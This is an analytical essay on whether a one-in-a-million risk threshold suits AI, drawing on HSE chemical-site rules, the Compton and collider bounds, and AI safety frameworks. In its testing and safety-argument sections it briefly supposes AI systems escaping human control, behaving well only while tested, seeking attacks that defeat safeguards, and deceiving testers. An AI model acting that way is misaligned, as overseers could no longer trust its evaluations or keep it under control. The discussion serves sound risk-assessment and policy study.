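HSE's advice on new buildings near chemical plants relied mainly on individual risk. According to O'Donnell, HSE considered the number of people in a proposed development but not those already living nearby. A town could therefore grow towards a plant one estate at a time, and the possible death toll would rise with each one. HSE had recognised in 1992 that such developments could add up to a significant national risk, though each added very little. By 2009 it was testing a method that counted the whole surrounding population. The tests covered seven sites in three local authority areas, and HSE hoped to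 introduce the method in 2010 or 2011.

HSE estimated that about 50 of Britain's roughly 1,400 major chemical sites were above the criterion. Some of those estimates were probably too high, because HSE has to assume that a site holds all the dangerous material it has permission to store. But even sites that meet the criterion add to the national risk. If all 1,400 were exactly at the limit, Britain could expect an accident with 50 or more deaths about every three and a half years.

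## Numerical limits proposed for global catastrophes, from physics to AI

HSE's criterion for major accidents applies to those that kill at least 50 people. A few physicists have proposed limits on the probability of a disaster that could kill everyone, ranging from three in a million to 1 in 10²². Most proposals for AI explain how to set such a limit but don't give a number.

### Compton's three in a million

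During the Second World War, scientists on the Manhattan Project wondered whether an atomic bomb could set fire to the atmosphere. The bomb splits heavy nuclei, but its heat can also make light nuclei fuse and release more energy. Edward Teller suggested that nitrogen nuclei in the air might fuse this way. J. Robert Oppenheimer went to Michigan to discuss the danger with Arthur Compton, another leader of the project.

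In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. She reported that he would have stopped the bomb tests if the chance of a global catastrophe had proved greater than three in a million, and that calculations had put it slightly lower. The world had about 2.3 billion people in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths. For any one person, this one-off risk was only three times the annual risk that HSE later called broadly acceptable.

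Compton may never have set this limit. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* points out that many of Buck's quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, which raises doubts about how much of the interview took place. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, thought Buck had misunderstood Compton. The physicist Adrian Kent drew the opposite conclusion in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2000). He reasoned that Compton could easily have disowned the figure and had every reason to, since it made him look as if he had gambled with humanity's future, yet Kent knew of no attempt by Compton to correct it.

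Whatever Compton said, the physics could not have produced such a number. Teller and two colleagues calculated that at any temperature the burning air would lose energy faster than fusion released it. They admitted a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way, but did not estimate it. In 2000, Kent asked Bethe about the figure through an intermediary, and Bethe suggested Compton had made it up "off the top of his head". In a 1991 interview quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Bethe called ignition "incredibly impossible".

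Even if a calculation shows that a disaster is impossible, the calculation may be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the improbable*, develop this point formally, using risk estimates for the Large Hadron Collider as a test case. An expert's figure is the probability of disaster if the expert's argument is sound, so the full probability has two parts:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

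Suppose the calculation gives a probability of zero, but there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that it contains a serious error, and a 1 in 100 chance of disaster if it does. The total risk of disaster is then one in a million. To meet a much stricter limit, the physicists would have to become more confident in their argument, since the calculated risk is already zero.

### The collider bounds

Around 2000, Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was preparing to smash gold nuclei together in a new collider, RHIC. Some people feared it could create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would absorb ordinary nuclei and keep growing until it consumed the Earth. Physicists had theoretical arguments against this possibility, and most experts found them convincing.

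Two groups also drew evidence from cosmic rays, which cause similar collisions in nature. Wit Busza and colleagues used the Moon's survival through 4.5 billion years of such collisions. Arnon Dar and colleagues used the observed rate of supernovae, because strangelets would also destroy stars. The table gives their upper bounds on the chance that ten years of experiments would destroy the Earth. The last column multiplies each bound by the 6 billion people then alive, as Kent did.

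| Evidence | Upper bound over ten years | Expected deaths at the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Moon, least cautious assumptions | 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 |
| Supernovae, main bound | 2 in 100 million | 120 |
| Moon, more cautious assumptions | 2 in a million | 12,000 |
| Moon, most cautious assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |

Dar and colleagues called their main bound "safe and stringent" and said that the collider could safely run for 500 million years. That is 50 million ten-year runs. If the risk were equal to the bound, the chance of destroying the Earth during that time would be about 63%.

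Busza and colleagues made a similar mistake. The first version of their paper gave bounds on the risk of catastrophe as weak as 1 in 10,000, or 600,000 expected deaths, and said that these left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, they removed such remarks and wrote that they were not trying to decide what risk was acceptable. Kent understood that the US government had authorised the experiments partly on the strength of the first version, and he knew of no effort to seek new approval.

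These figures are upper bounds, and the true risk may well have been zero. Kent argued that anyone who relies on a bound alone should ask whether they would go ahead if the risk were exactly that high. Busza's group gave a better defence in its revised paper, which treated the theoretical arguments as sufficient by themselves.

The Moon's survival was also weaker evidence than it seemed. Kent showed that if the risk were at the stated bounds, cosmic rays would have created an average of one dangerous strangelet over the Moon's lifetime, leaving the Moon a 37% chance of surviving. A risk can be ruled out with 95% confidence only if it would have produced an average of about three, so each bound should be about three times higher.

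### Kent's limits

Kent wanted scientists to agree on an acceptable risk before planning a dangerous experiment, with advice from experts who had no stake in it. He worked out possible limits in three steps.

1. Expected deaths should be well below one. With 6 billion people alive, the chance of killing everyone must then be far below 1.6 in 10 billion. Kent argued that nobody would have authorised the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 people, and that a risk-averse society should consider a small chance of killing everyone at least as bad as the certain death of the expected number.

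2. The limit should be consistent with radiation policy. For waste sites, Britain's National Radiological Protection Board wanted operators to keep reducing the risk to the most exposed people until it was below one in a million per year. Kent assumed that a typical accident would kill about five people, which gives 5 in a million expected deaths per year. Dividing by 6 billion gives roughly 1 in 10¹⁵ per year.

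3. Future generations should count. If 10 billion people at a time live on Earth for another billion years, each for a century, there will be 10¹⁷ of them. That is 10 million times the present population in round figures, so the limit falls to 1 in 10²² per year.

In his second step, Kent scales the British one-in-a-million figure up to the whole world. The result depends heavily on which rule he scales. HSE's 50-death criterion allows up to 0.01 expected deaths per year from one site. Dividing that by a world population of 6 billion gives a limit of about 1 in 600 billion per year, which is well over a thousand times laxer than Kent's.

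The third step assumes that it is a loss if future people never exist. Kent cited the Board's policy of protecting both present and future people. But that policy limits the radiation reaching people who will exist, and does not imply that anyone is harmed by never being born. Kent admitted that it was hard to say who suffers the loss. He suggested asking whether it would be far worse for everyone to die than for almost everyone to die. The number of immediate deaths is nearly the same, so those who answer yes place a high value on future generations.

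Alvaro de Rujula, who led CERN's panel on the question, called it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. A more substantial objection is that Kent's limits leave out the benefits of research. Kent partly agreed, since a discovery in physics might have more than a 1 in 10¹⁵ chance of eventually saving many lives. But benefits can justify a risk without making it negligible, and the physicists had claimed the bounds alone were reassuring.

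Some people at CERN and Brookhaven preferred an "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk is acceptable if it is below about 1 in a billion per year. An asteroid 10 kilometres across hits the Earth about once in 100 million years and might wipe out humanity, so the natural risk of extinction from such an impact is between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion per year. Kent compared this reasoning to that of an industry that kills 10,000 people a year and defends itself by pointing out that everyone dies eventually. His objection resembles Peterson's to thresholds based on natural hazards. Kent also noted that governments might be able to deflect an asteroid.

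### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, is the main proposal on method for AI. It covers the most capable general-purpose models, which developers call frontier AI. A risk threshold limits how likely a particular harm may be. A capability threshold requires the developer to add safeguards if a model can do a particular thing, such as give useful instructions for making a biological weapon. Regulators also use compute thresholds, which are based on the amount of computation used in training. The EU's AI Act sets one at 10²⁵ operations.

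Koessler and colleagues would use compute only as an initial filter, because it is a poor guide to danger. Capabilities are a better guide and fairly easy to test. A risk threshold addresses the harm itself, but current estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to be the basis for deciding whether a company may release a model. They therefore recommend that companies set risk thresholds, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions.

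Suppose, for example, that a regulator allows a model to add at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a deadly biological attack. Analysts expect ten groups a year to try to use the model for such an attack, and believe that a model with a certain level of skill in biology would raise each group's chance of success by 1 in 10,000. The added risk is then about 1 in 1,000 per year, ten times the limit. That level of skill becomes a capability threshold, and the company may release a model that reaches it only with safeguards that stop at least 90% of the groups. If the analysts had expected 100 groups, the safeguards would have to stop at least 99%.

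Risk thresholds let companies compare different dangers. Without them, a company might unknowingly accept a much higher risk from cyberattacks than from biological weapons. Setting the limit in advance also stops a company from deciding afterwards that whatever risk it finds is acceptable. But the limit gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate of the risk. Koessler and colleagues suggest having a different assessor for each stage of an attack, from the first idea to the release of the weapon. An assessor who sees only one stage will find it harder to steer the total estimate towards a desired answer.

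They do not propose a number for AI. Whoever does will first have to decide how many hazards it covers. American rocket launches, for example, once had separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic gas and blast. Regulators replaced these with a combined limit of 100 in a million, which is about the same as the three added together. The number for AI also needs a time period. A year would suit companies' business cycles, but a terrorist group might take longer to develop a weapon. The harm could also occur in any country.

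Koessler and colleagues report that most regulators seem to have copied their thresholds from other industries or countries, which may explain why so many use one in a million per year for individual risk. The limits vary more for accidents that could kill 1,000 people, from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year. For AI, Koessler and colleagues think a cost-benefit analysis may be necessary, because no other industry offers comparable benefits. Maritime regulators estimated benefits from company revenues, but revenues would miss much of the value of scientific advances made with AI. Koessler and colleagues would prefer regulators to set the limits, since the public bears the risk.

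### The Paris discussion and the comparison with older industries

In February 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute and the OECD brought together AI developers and people from the nuclear and aviation industries at the AI Action Summit in Paris. The OECD's account of the discussion, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, warns to "beware the analogy" with those industries. US aviation guidance limits the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing to 1 in a billion per flight hour. Participants thought a comparable limit for AI would be hard to set because the systems keep changing, have many uses and have caused few recorded incidents to learn from.

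Others replied that nuclear power was also new when its engineers began discussing thresholds. The timing supports this, since Farmer proposed his line for reactors in 1967, little more than a decade after the first commercial nuclear power station opened. But nuclear engineers could estimate the risk of an accident from the failure rates of pumps and valves, while AI developers have no comparable list of parts to work from.

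In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan of the International Center for Future Generations find that governments usually define acceptable risk in the nuclear, food, pharmaceutical and aviation industries, and companies have to prove that they meet the standard. The US nuclear regulator, for example, wants the chance of damage to a reactor's core to be below 1 in 10,000 per year, and the chance of a large radioactive release below one in a million. AI companies, by contrast, mostly set their own rules. Behrens and Özcan add that governments have often introduced safety rules only after a disaster. The United States, for instance, passed its law on the safety of federal dams in 1978, two years after the Teton Dam collapsed.

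Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Berkeley, considered a wider range of harms in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*. Their paper covers discrimination, manipulation and socioeconomic disruption as well as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human oversight. Their first draft covered only deliberate misuse of advanced capabilities, but workshop participants persuaded them that the gradual effects of AI in important services could also be intolerable.

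Raman and colleagues recommend setting thresholds with a margin of safety, comparing each model with a suitable baseline, and plotting the likelihood of each harm against its severity. They call for "good, not perfect" thresholds and prefer to err on the side of safety when data are scarce. They decline to draw explicit red lines. A single probability of death would not cover so many kinds of harm. The chance of mass discrimination, for example, needs its own scale, and someone has to decide how it compares with the chance of mass death.

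### What companies and the EU have adopted

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. The agreement allowed them to base these thresholds on capabilities, safeguards or other factors instead of risk estimates, so a company could keep its promise without stating a probability.

By June 2025, every member of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had published a safety framework. The forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes two stages that most of these frameworks share. The company first checks whether a model has a dangerous capability. If it does, the company decides whether its safeguards reduce the risk enough to continue training the model or release it. The table shows how five members described that decision and what they compared the model with.

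| Company | Test for going ahead | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Safeguards "appropriately mitigate the risks" | Public research and existing tools |
| Anthropic | An assessment finds the safeguards adequate | The situation in 2023, before counting safeguards |
| Meta | The model's risk rating: "moderate", "high" or "critical" | Outcomes that existing tools already allow |
| Microsoft | Safeguards "effectively reduce potential harms" | Existing tools, including open models |
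| OpenAI | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Existing risk, including rivals' models |

None of these tests includes a probability. The Frontier Model Forum describes estimates of AI risk as "more qualitative" than those in nuclear engineering, and says that when developers give numbers, they often rely on expert opinion. Two companies could therefore apply the same test to the same model and disagree about the risk by a factor of a thousand without either breaking its own rules.

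The comparisons in the last column can also let the total risk grow. If each new model only has to add little to the risk from existing models, the starting point rises with every release, which the Forum calls "risk creep". For example, if 50 models each add a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of catastrophe, the total is about 1 in 200. A fixed starting point such as 2023 avoids this, but the Forum warns that it could put a careful company at a disadvantage to less strict rivals. OpenAI's framework allowed it to relax its safeguards if a rival released a similar model without them, provided that this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Google warned that whether it adopted its own measures might depend on what other companies did.

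European rules have also set limits in words rather than numbers. The AI Act requires the remaining risk from a high-risk system to be "judged to be acceptable". For general-purpose models, it calls for measures proportionate to the severity and probability of the risks. The EU has been turning these duties into more detailed guidance in a Code of Practice. The second draft, from December 2024, asked developers to describe when they would stop because they could not keep a risk "below an unacceptable level". Under that wording, developers decide what level is unacceptable.

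### The Compton constant

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), the physicist Max Tegmark and his co-authors define the "Compton constant", named after Compton, as the probability that powerful AI escapes human control. The constant is a quantity to estimate rather than a limit, but they expect accurate estimates to influence policy. They give Compton's own figure as 3 in 100,000, ten times what Buck reported, and call the story apocryphal.

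Their estimate would come from a model of oversight in which weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones in successive steps. It covers a single attempt at such oversight, so the yearly risk also depends on how many attempts developers make. If each attempt has a three-in-a-million chance of losing control and developers make 1,000 attempts a year, the yearly risk is about 3 in 1,000. A limit on the risk per attempt would therefore have to come with a limit on the number of attempts.

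### Russell's limit

In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and president of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, takes the acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown to be 1 in 10 million per year. He concludes that the acceptable chance of extinction must be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion, because extinction would be much worse. A Shortform (2025) summary of a podcast interview with him gives the limit as less than 1 in 100 million per year.

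The table sets this beside the limits from physics. To make them comparable, the last column uses today's population of about 8 billion throughout.

| Limit | Harm | Probability | What it covers | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compton, as Buck reported | Global catastrophe | 3 in a million, once | The first atomic bomb tests | 24,000 |
| Russell | Human extinction | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion per year | AI, scope not specified | 8 to 80 per year |
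| Asteroid test | Human extinction | 1 in a billion per year | One artificial hazard | 8 per year |
| Kent, from radiation policy | Death of everyone | 1 in 10¹⁵ per year | One artificial hazard | 0.000008 per year |

Russell starts from a limit for nuclear meltdowns that is a thousand times lower than the US target for core damage and ten times lower than the target for a large release. He then makes the limit for extinction only 10 to 100 times stricter, which is lenient given how many more people would die. If a meltdown killed 1,000 people, extinction would kill 8 million times as many, and a limit in proportion to deaths would be about 1 in 80 trillion per year.

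Russell also said that today's AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow". That would require an extinction risk of about 1 in 1,000 per year. The same article reports that Sundar Pichai of Google put the chance of catastrophic harm from AI at 10%, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic put it at 25%. A 10% chance spread evenly over a century is about 1 in 1,000 per year, which matches Russell's claim. Spread over a decade, it would be about 1 in 100 per year, putting AI ten times further above his limit. The executives' figures also refer to catastrophic harm, which need not mean extinction.

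Russell told NDTV that governments should set an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence, which would mean separate limits for disasters short of extinction. Before anyone could enforce his limit for extinction, it would also have to specify whether it covers the whole industry or each model. If 100 models shared an industry-wide limit equally, each would be allowed a risk of between 1 in 100 billion and 1 in 10 billion per year. If the limit applied to each model, the 100 models together could carry a risk as high as 1 in a million per year.

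## Whether the threshold transfers to population-wide AI harm

Suppose an AI system has a one-in-a-million chance per year of killing everyone on Earth. Each person's risk of dying from it is one in a million per year, the level that HSE calls broadly acceptable. But the world has about 8.2 billion people, so the system causes about 8,200 expected deaths a year. A chemical site that just meets HSE's 50-death criterion causes 0.01 expected deaths a year if its only serious accident would kill exactly 50 people.

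A regulator also has to decide how many systems may each run this risk. Koessler and colleagues report that Britain's nuclear regulator states its one-in-a-million level per plant-year, which gives every plant its own allowance. If 100 AI systems each had that allowance and failed independently, the chance that at least one of them killed everyone would be

1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0001

or about 1 in 10,000 per year. That equals HSE's upper limit for a member of the public near a large plant, and it implies about 820,000 expected deaths a year. Over 70 years the chance would reach 0.7%.

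The combined chance would be lower if the systems tended to fail together. If all 100 were copies of one model, and the same flaw would make every copy fail at once, the combined chance could be as low as one in a million. But it could exceed 1 in 10,000 if assessors examined each system alone and missed disasters that several systems could cause only by interacting.

### Extending the F-N lines

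British and Dutch officials set their societal risk limits for industrial accidents, and HSE doubted that its criterion would suit even a burst dam. The officials did not extrapolate these limits to the death of everyone. Extending HSE's criterion at a slope of −1 keeps expected deaths at 0.01 per year, so the limit for 8.2 billion deaths is about 1 in a trillion per year. The Dutch formula, 0.001 / *N*², gives about 1.5 in 10²³.

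| Rule | Yearly limit for killing 8.2 billion people | Expected deaths per year at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| HSE's broadly acceptable level for one person | 1 in a million | 8,200 |
| Canvey line, 1992, extended | 1 in 82 billion | 0.1 |
| HSE 50-death criterion, 2001, extended | 1 in 820 billion | 0.01 |
| Dutch guide value, extended | 1.5 in 10²³ | about 10⁻¹³ |

The Dutch value is 100 times stricter than the extended HSE criterion for accidents with ten deaths, and 82 billion times stricter for the death of everyone. Almost all of the increase comes from the slope, which officials chose with much smaller accidents in mind. The slope makes a moderate difference at a chemical works but determines nearly the whole answer for human extinction, so neither the Dutch nor the HSE figure is a credible estimate of the extinction risk officials would allow.

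The extrapolation does support a weaker conclusion. A line through HSE's 50-death point would permit a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone only if its slope were about −0.28, much shallower than the slopes of −1 or steeper that officials in both countries chose. At a slope of −0.28, an accident with ten times as many deaths would have to be only 1.9 times rarer, so each death would count for less as the death toll rose.

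One could argue for a laxer limit because HSE's criterion covers a single site, while AI is a whole industry. Britain has about 1,400 major chemical sites. Giving AI the combined allowance of all of them would raise the limit to about 1 in 590 million per year, which is within the range Stuart Russell proposed. That limit is still almost 600 times stricter than one in a million.

### What made the figure reasonable

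The one-in-a-million threshold was easier to defend for food residues and factories because the harms were small and separate, regulators could compare them with a known background, survivors could correct mistakes, and people could identify the benefits. An AI system that might kill everyone meets only the last of these conditions, and only partly.

If people faced separate risks at HSE's level, about one in a million would die each year, and a country could plan for those deaths and carry on. The AI system would average 8,200 deaths a year, but in any actual year it would kill either nobody or everybody.

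HSE justified its level partly by noting that it adds only a ten-thousandth to the ordinary yearly risk of death, about 1 in 100. For the death of everyone, the comparable background risk is that of natural extinction. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate of about one in a billion per year for a large asteroid impact. An AI system at HSE's level would pose 1,000 times that risk. To add only a ten-thousandth to the asteroid risk, the system's risk would have to be no more than 1 in 10 trillion per year. Including other natural hazards would raise the background risk, but they are harder to measure.

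Survivors can also learn from ordinary accidents. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) reports that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, before a better theory of civil engineering brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. HSE's definition of a tolerable risk assumes that somebody will keep the risk under review. That is possible after an AI disaster that most people survive, such as a cyberattack on a power grid, but not after extinction.

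The benefits of AI may be larger than those of any chemical plant, so this condition is the least weakened of the four. But the benefits are hard to match to the risks. Electricity kills about one Briton in a million each year, and the people exposed to that risk also use it to heat their homes. A new AI model could endanger people who never use it, and its benefit is only what it adds beyond existing models.

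### The case that one in a million is too lax

Critics can object to the figure even if they count only people alive today. Ord and colleagues, like Kent, hold that a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as killing the expected number of people for certain. On that view, running the AI system for a year is at least as bad as killing 8,200 people, which no regulator would call broadly acceptable.

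Even people who care only about their own safety have a reason to want a stricter limit. HSE values removing a one-in-a-million risk at about £1 a year per person, so removing it for 8.2 billion people is worth about £8.2 billion a year. The total would be lower if it reflected what people in poorer countries can afford, but a precaution costing £1 billion a year could still be good value.

Counting future generations strengthens the case. Ord and colleagues write that the destruction of the Earth would end all of humanity's potential, and that this may be a greater loss than the deaths of everyone alive. They don't say how much greater, so a count of present deaths is a minimum. If extinction were only ten times as bad as 8.2 billion deaths, a one-in-a-million chance of it would be as bad as 82,000 deaths. People who think it is no loss if someone never exists will reject this argument,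 but the figure of 8,200 expected deaths counts only people alive today.

### The case that it is too strict

A limit can also increase deaths. Suppose an AI system has a one-in-a-million yearly risk of killing everyone but would help doctors save 100,000 people a year. On average it would save about twelve times as many people as it killed, so banning it would cause a large net loss of life. The extended HSE line would forbid even a system with a one-in-a-billion yearly risk, which amounts to about eight expected deaths a year.

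AI might also reduce other threats to humanity. Suppose pandemics, wars and asteroids together have a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of ending humanity, and an AI system would cut that chance by a fifth, or two in a million, while adding a risk of one in a million itself. Blocking the system would make extinction more likely, so anyone who cares about future generations should want it to go ahead.

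Ord and colleagues consider a more general worry, that their reasoning would prohibit even dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that this will not destroy the world. They reply that there is no plausible way for it to do so, and that *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end in disaster, so the possible losses cancel out. They may not cancel out for advanced AI, which could plausibly cause a catastrophe or prevent one, so a regulator has to estimate how likely each is.

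The answer also depends on the alternative to deploying the system now. If developers could provide the same medical help five years later with a safer system, 500,000 people would die because of the delay. If only people alive today are counted, the delay would be worthwhile as long as it reduced the chance of extinction by more than about 1 in 16,000. It would easily be justified if it removed a 1 in 100 risk, but not if the total risk were only one in a million.

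Many experts think the risk from AI is well above one in a million. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, divides AI risks into 24 kinds. For 18 of them, experts put the chance of catastrophic harm over the next five years at 10% or more if current trends continue. Even with pragmatic safeguards, they put the chance above 5% for every kind. A 10% chance over five years is about 2% per year, or some 20,000 times one in a million.

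These estimates are for catastrophic harm, not extinction. The survey's examples were more than a million deaths or losses of more than $100 billion, so a disaster that killed nobody could count. The kinds of risk that stayed above 10% even with safeguards included inequality and unemployment. Still, if only one in a thousand of these catastrophes killed everyone, a single kind of risk at the 10% level would carry a chance of extinction of about 20 in a million per year. Even if one in a million is too strict a threshold, that may do little to justify AI systems whose risk is thousands of times higher.

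### How long a safety record would have to be

Other critics think the figure is unusable, whether or not it is the right one, because nobody can check that an AI system meets it. The most direct check would be a long record without a catastrophe. If catastrophes happen at a steady rate *r* per year, the chance of none in *T* system-years is e^(−*rT*). To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million, a regulator needs a record so long that a system at exactly that rate would have only a 5% chance of achieving it:

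e^(−*T* / 1,000,000) = 0.05, so *T* ≈ 3 million system-years

A thousand independent systems would take 3,000 years to accumulate 3 million system-years. A million copies of one model could do so in three years, but they would share the model's flaws, so their records would not be independent evidence. The extended HSE criterion would require a record of about 2.5 trillion system-years.

The test would also be far too dangerous. If the true rate were exactly one in a million, running the systems for three million system-years would have a 95% chance of killing everyone. The systems would have a 95% chance of passing only if the true rate were about 1 in 58 million.

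In a more practical example from Dalrymple and colleagues, a driverless car covers a million miles without a test driver having to intervene, so its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. By the formula above, "probably" means 63% confidence, and 95% confidence would take three million miles without an intervention. They add that this may no longer hold if other drivers become more aggressive around driverless cars. An AI system that can recognise a test might also behave well only while the test lasts. Ordinary testing misses a lot as well. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release.

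Engineers in other industries avoid waiting millions of years by testing parts separately and combining the results. Two safeguards that each fail once in 1,000 attempts will fail together once in a million, provided their failures are independent. About 3,000 trials of each without a failure are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that its failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. But if one attack in 10,000 defeats both safeguards, they fail together at least 100 times as often as calculated. A capable AI system might look for such an attack.

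A figure of one in a million can therefore deserve more confidence for a well-tested machine than for an AI model. Lundgren and Stefánsson illustrate the difference with two coins. One is known to be fair, and the other has either two heads or two tails. Both have a 50% chance of landing heads on the next toss, but the evidence for that figure is much better for the fair coin. They note that if confidence matters, a regulator with weak evidence might need a lower threshold or have to do without one.

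### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

Nobody can observe such a low rate directly, so a developer has to argue for it, and the argument may contain a mistake, as with the calculations about the atomic bomb. Ord and colleagues imagine a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. They suppose the report has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being seriously flawed and that, if it is, the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. The total risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. An AI system with that report would appear to meet HSE's individual criterion comfortably, but its total risk would be slightly too high.

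A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Many flawed papers never need retracting. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1% to 2% of the time, even though a mistake could kill the patient. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors.

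Longer arguments are also more likely to contain a mistake. One safety analysis of the RHIC collider took around 30 steps to reach a risk estimate below two in a billion per year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%.

Good scientists make such mistakes even when the stakes are high. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and killed a Japanese fisherman. RHIC had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in its safety case. The case relied on the Earth's survival, which was weaker evidence than it seemed because nobody would be alive to observe the alternative. Their corrected estimate of the risk was still less than 1 in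 a trillion per year.

When a report puts a risk at one in a billion, doubt about the report raises the estimate, because almost any other value is higher. Ord and colleagues accept that for ordinary risks, an error could just as easily make the risk look too high. They also consider the chance that their own paper is wrong. Even if there is a 90% chance that their method is wrong and readers should take the report at face value, the combined estimate is about 1 in 10 million, still 100 times the report's figure.

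The possibility that a safety argument is flawed creates a problem for people who want a limit much stricter than one in a million. If an argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed must be below 1 in 1,000 to meet a limit of one in a million. To meet the extended HSE criterion, that chance must be below about 1 in 800 million. Nobody could defend a figure that low for a powerful AI system whose safety case had just failed. Even if a stricter limit is morally right, it may be too strict for any single argument to show that a system meets it.

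Several independent arguments can support a lower risk estimate than one can, when each covers part of the risk left by the one before. A safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider first argued that any tiny black holes the collider made would evaporate. If they did not, they would probably keep an electric charge, and charged black holes made by cosmic rays would already have caused visible damage. If they were both stable and neutral, either they would grow too slowly to matter or those made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed old stars.

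AI developers could likewise argue that a model lacks a dangerous skill, that it could not use such a skill unnoticed, and that operators could stop it in time. If each argument had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the chance that all three were wrong would be 1 in a billion. But if the model had deceived its testers, all three could be wrong at once.

Ord and colleagues also recommend checking a risk model against smaller and more common disasters. If a model predicted one minor loss-of-control incident in ten years and five occurred in the first year, nobody should trust its estimate for extinction. Accurate predictions of small incidents would be weaker evidence in favor of that estimate, because extinction might happen in a completely different way.

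### Risk assessment for AI since 2025

Probabilistic risk assessment breaks a possible disaster into steps, estimates the probability of each and combines the estimates. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 as the first large-scale use of the method on a complex engineered system. The method assumes that engineers can identify in advance most of the ways a system might fail.

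*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains that this assumption is doubtful for AI because an AI system has no parts with known failure rates and may find new ways to fail. The paper compares assessing an AI system to assessing a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. In its framework, assessors trace how a system's abilities could lead to harm in society, write down every assumption, and place likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as powers of ten, instead of giving exact values.

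Broad probability bands reflect uncertainty better than precise figures, but they are hard to compare with a limit of one in a million. Suppose a disaster requires six steps, and an assessor can say only that each step has a probability between 10% and 100%. The chance of the whole sequence could then be anywhere from one in a million to near certainty. The true probabilities are unlikely to all fall at the same end of their bands, but the assessor still could not show that the system met the threshold.

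Assessors may also overlook some possible disasters entirely. *Dark Speculation* (2025) identifies this as the main limitation of current analysis, since nobody can assign a probability to a catastrophe that nobody has thought of. It proposes that one group write detailed scenarios while another, working independently, estimates their likelihood and damage as an insurer would. This should produce a better list of disasters but cannot show that the list is complete. Adding up the risks of the listed disasters therefore gives only a minimum for the total risk, which a regulator cannot use to confirm that the total is below a limit.

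The lack of agreed methods is already a legal problem. Jackson and colleagues report that the EU's Code of Practice requires developers of the most advanced models to use "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it, and they find no consensus on what it is. They held a workshop with 22 experts and compared two leading approaches, one that estimates the risk of detailed scenarios and one that uses Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram of how each event changes the probability of others, so it can represent safeguards that tend to fail together. But it needs many probabilities that experts struggle to estimate reliably.

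Other industries also rarely rely on numerical limits alone. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines all combined probability estimates with firm guarantees against unacceptable events. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) give "no single failure shall cause loss of life" as an example of such a guarantee. An inspector can check a design against that rule without estimating a probability as small as one in a million.

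Touzet and colleagues want AI regulation to use both. Developers would model the risks, independent experts would audit the models, and regulators would compare the results with limits set in advance. But Touzet and colleagues concede that firm guarantees are hard to give for today's AI systems, because developers train these systems rather than designing their internal workings by hand.

### What a mathematical guarantee leaves out

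Dalrymple and colleagues propose to prove such guarantees using three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, including how often society will tolerate harms of different sizes. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification, or calculates an upper bound on the chance that it does not.

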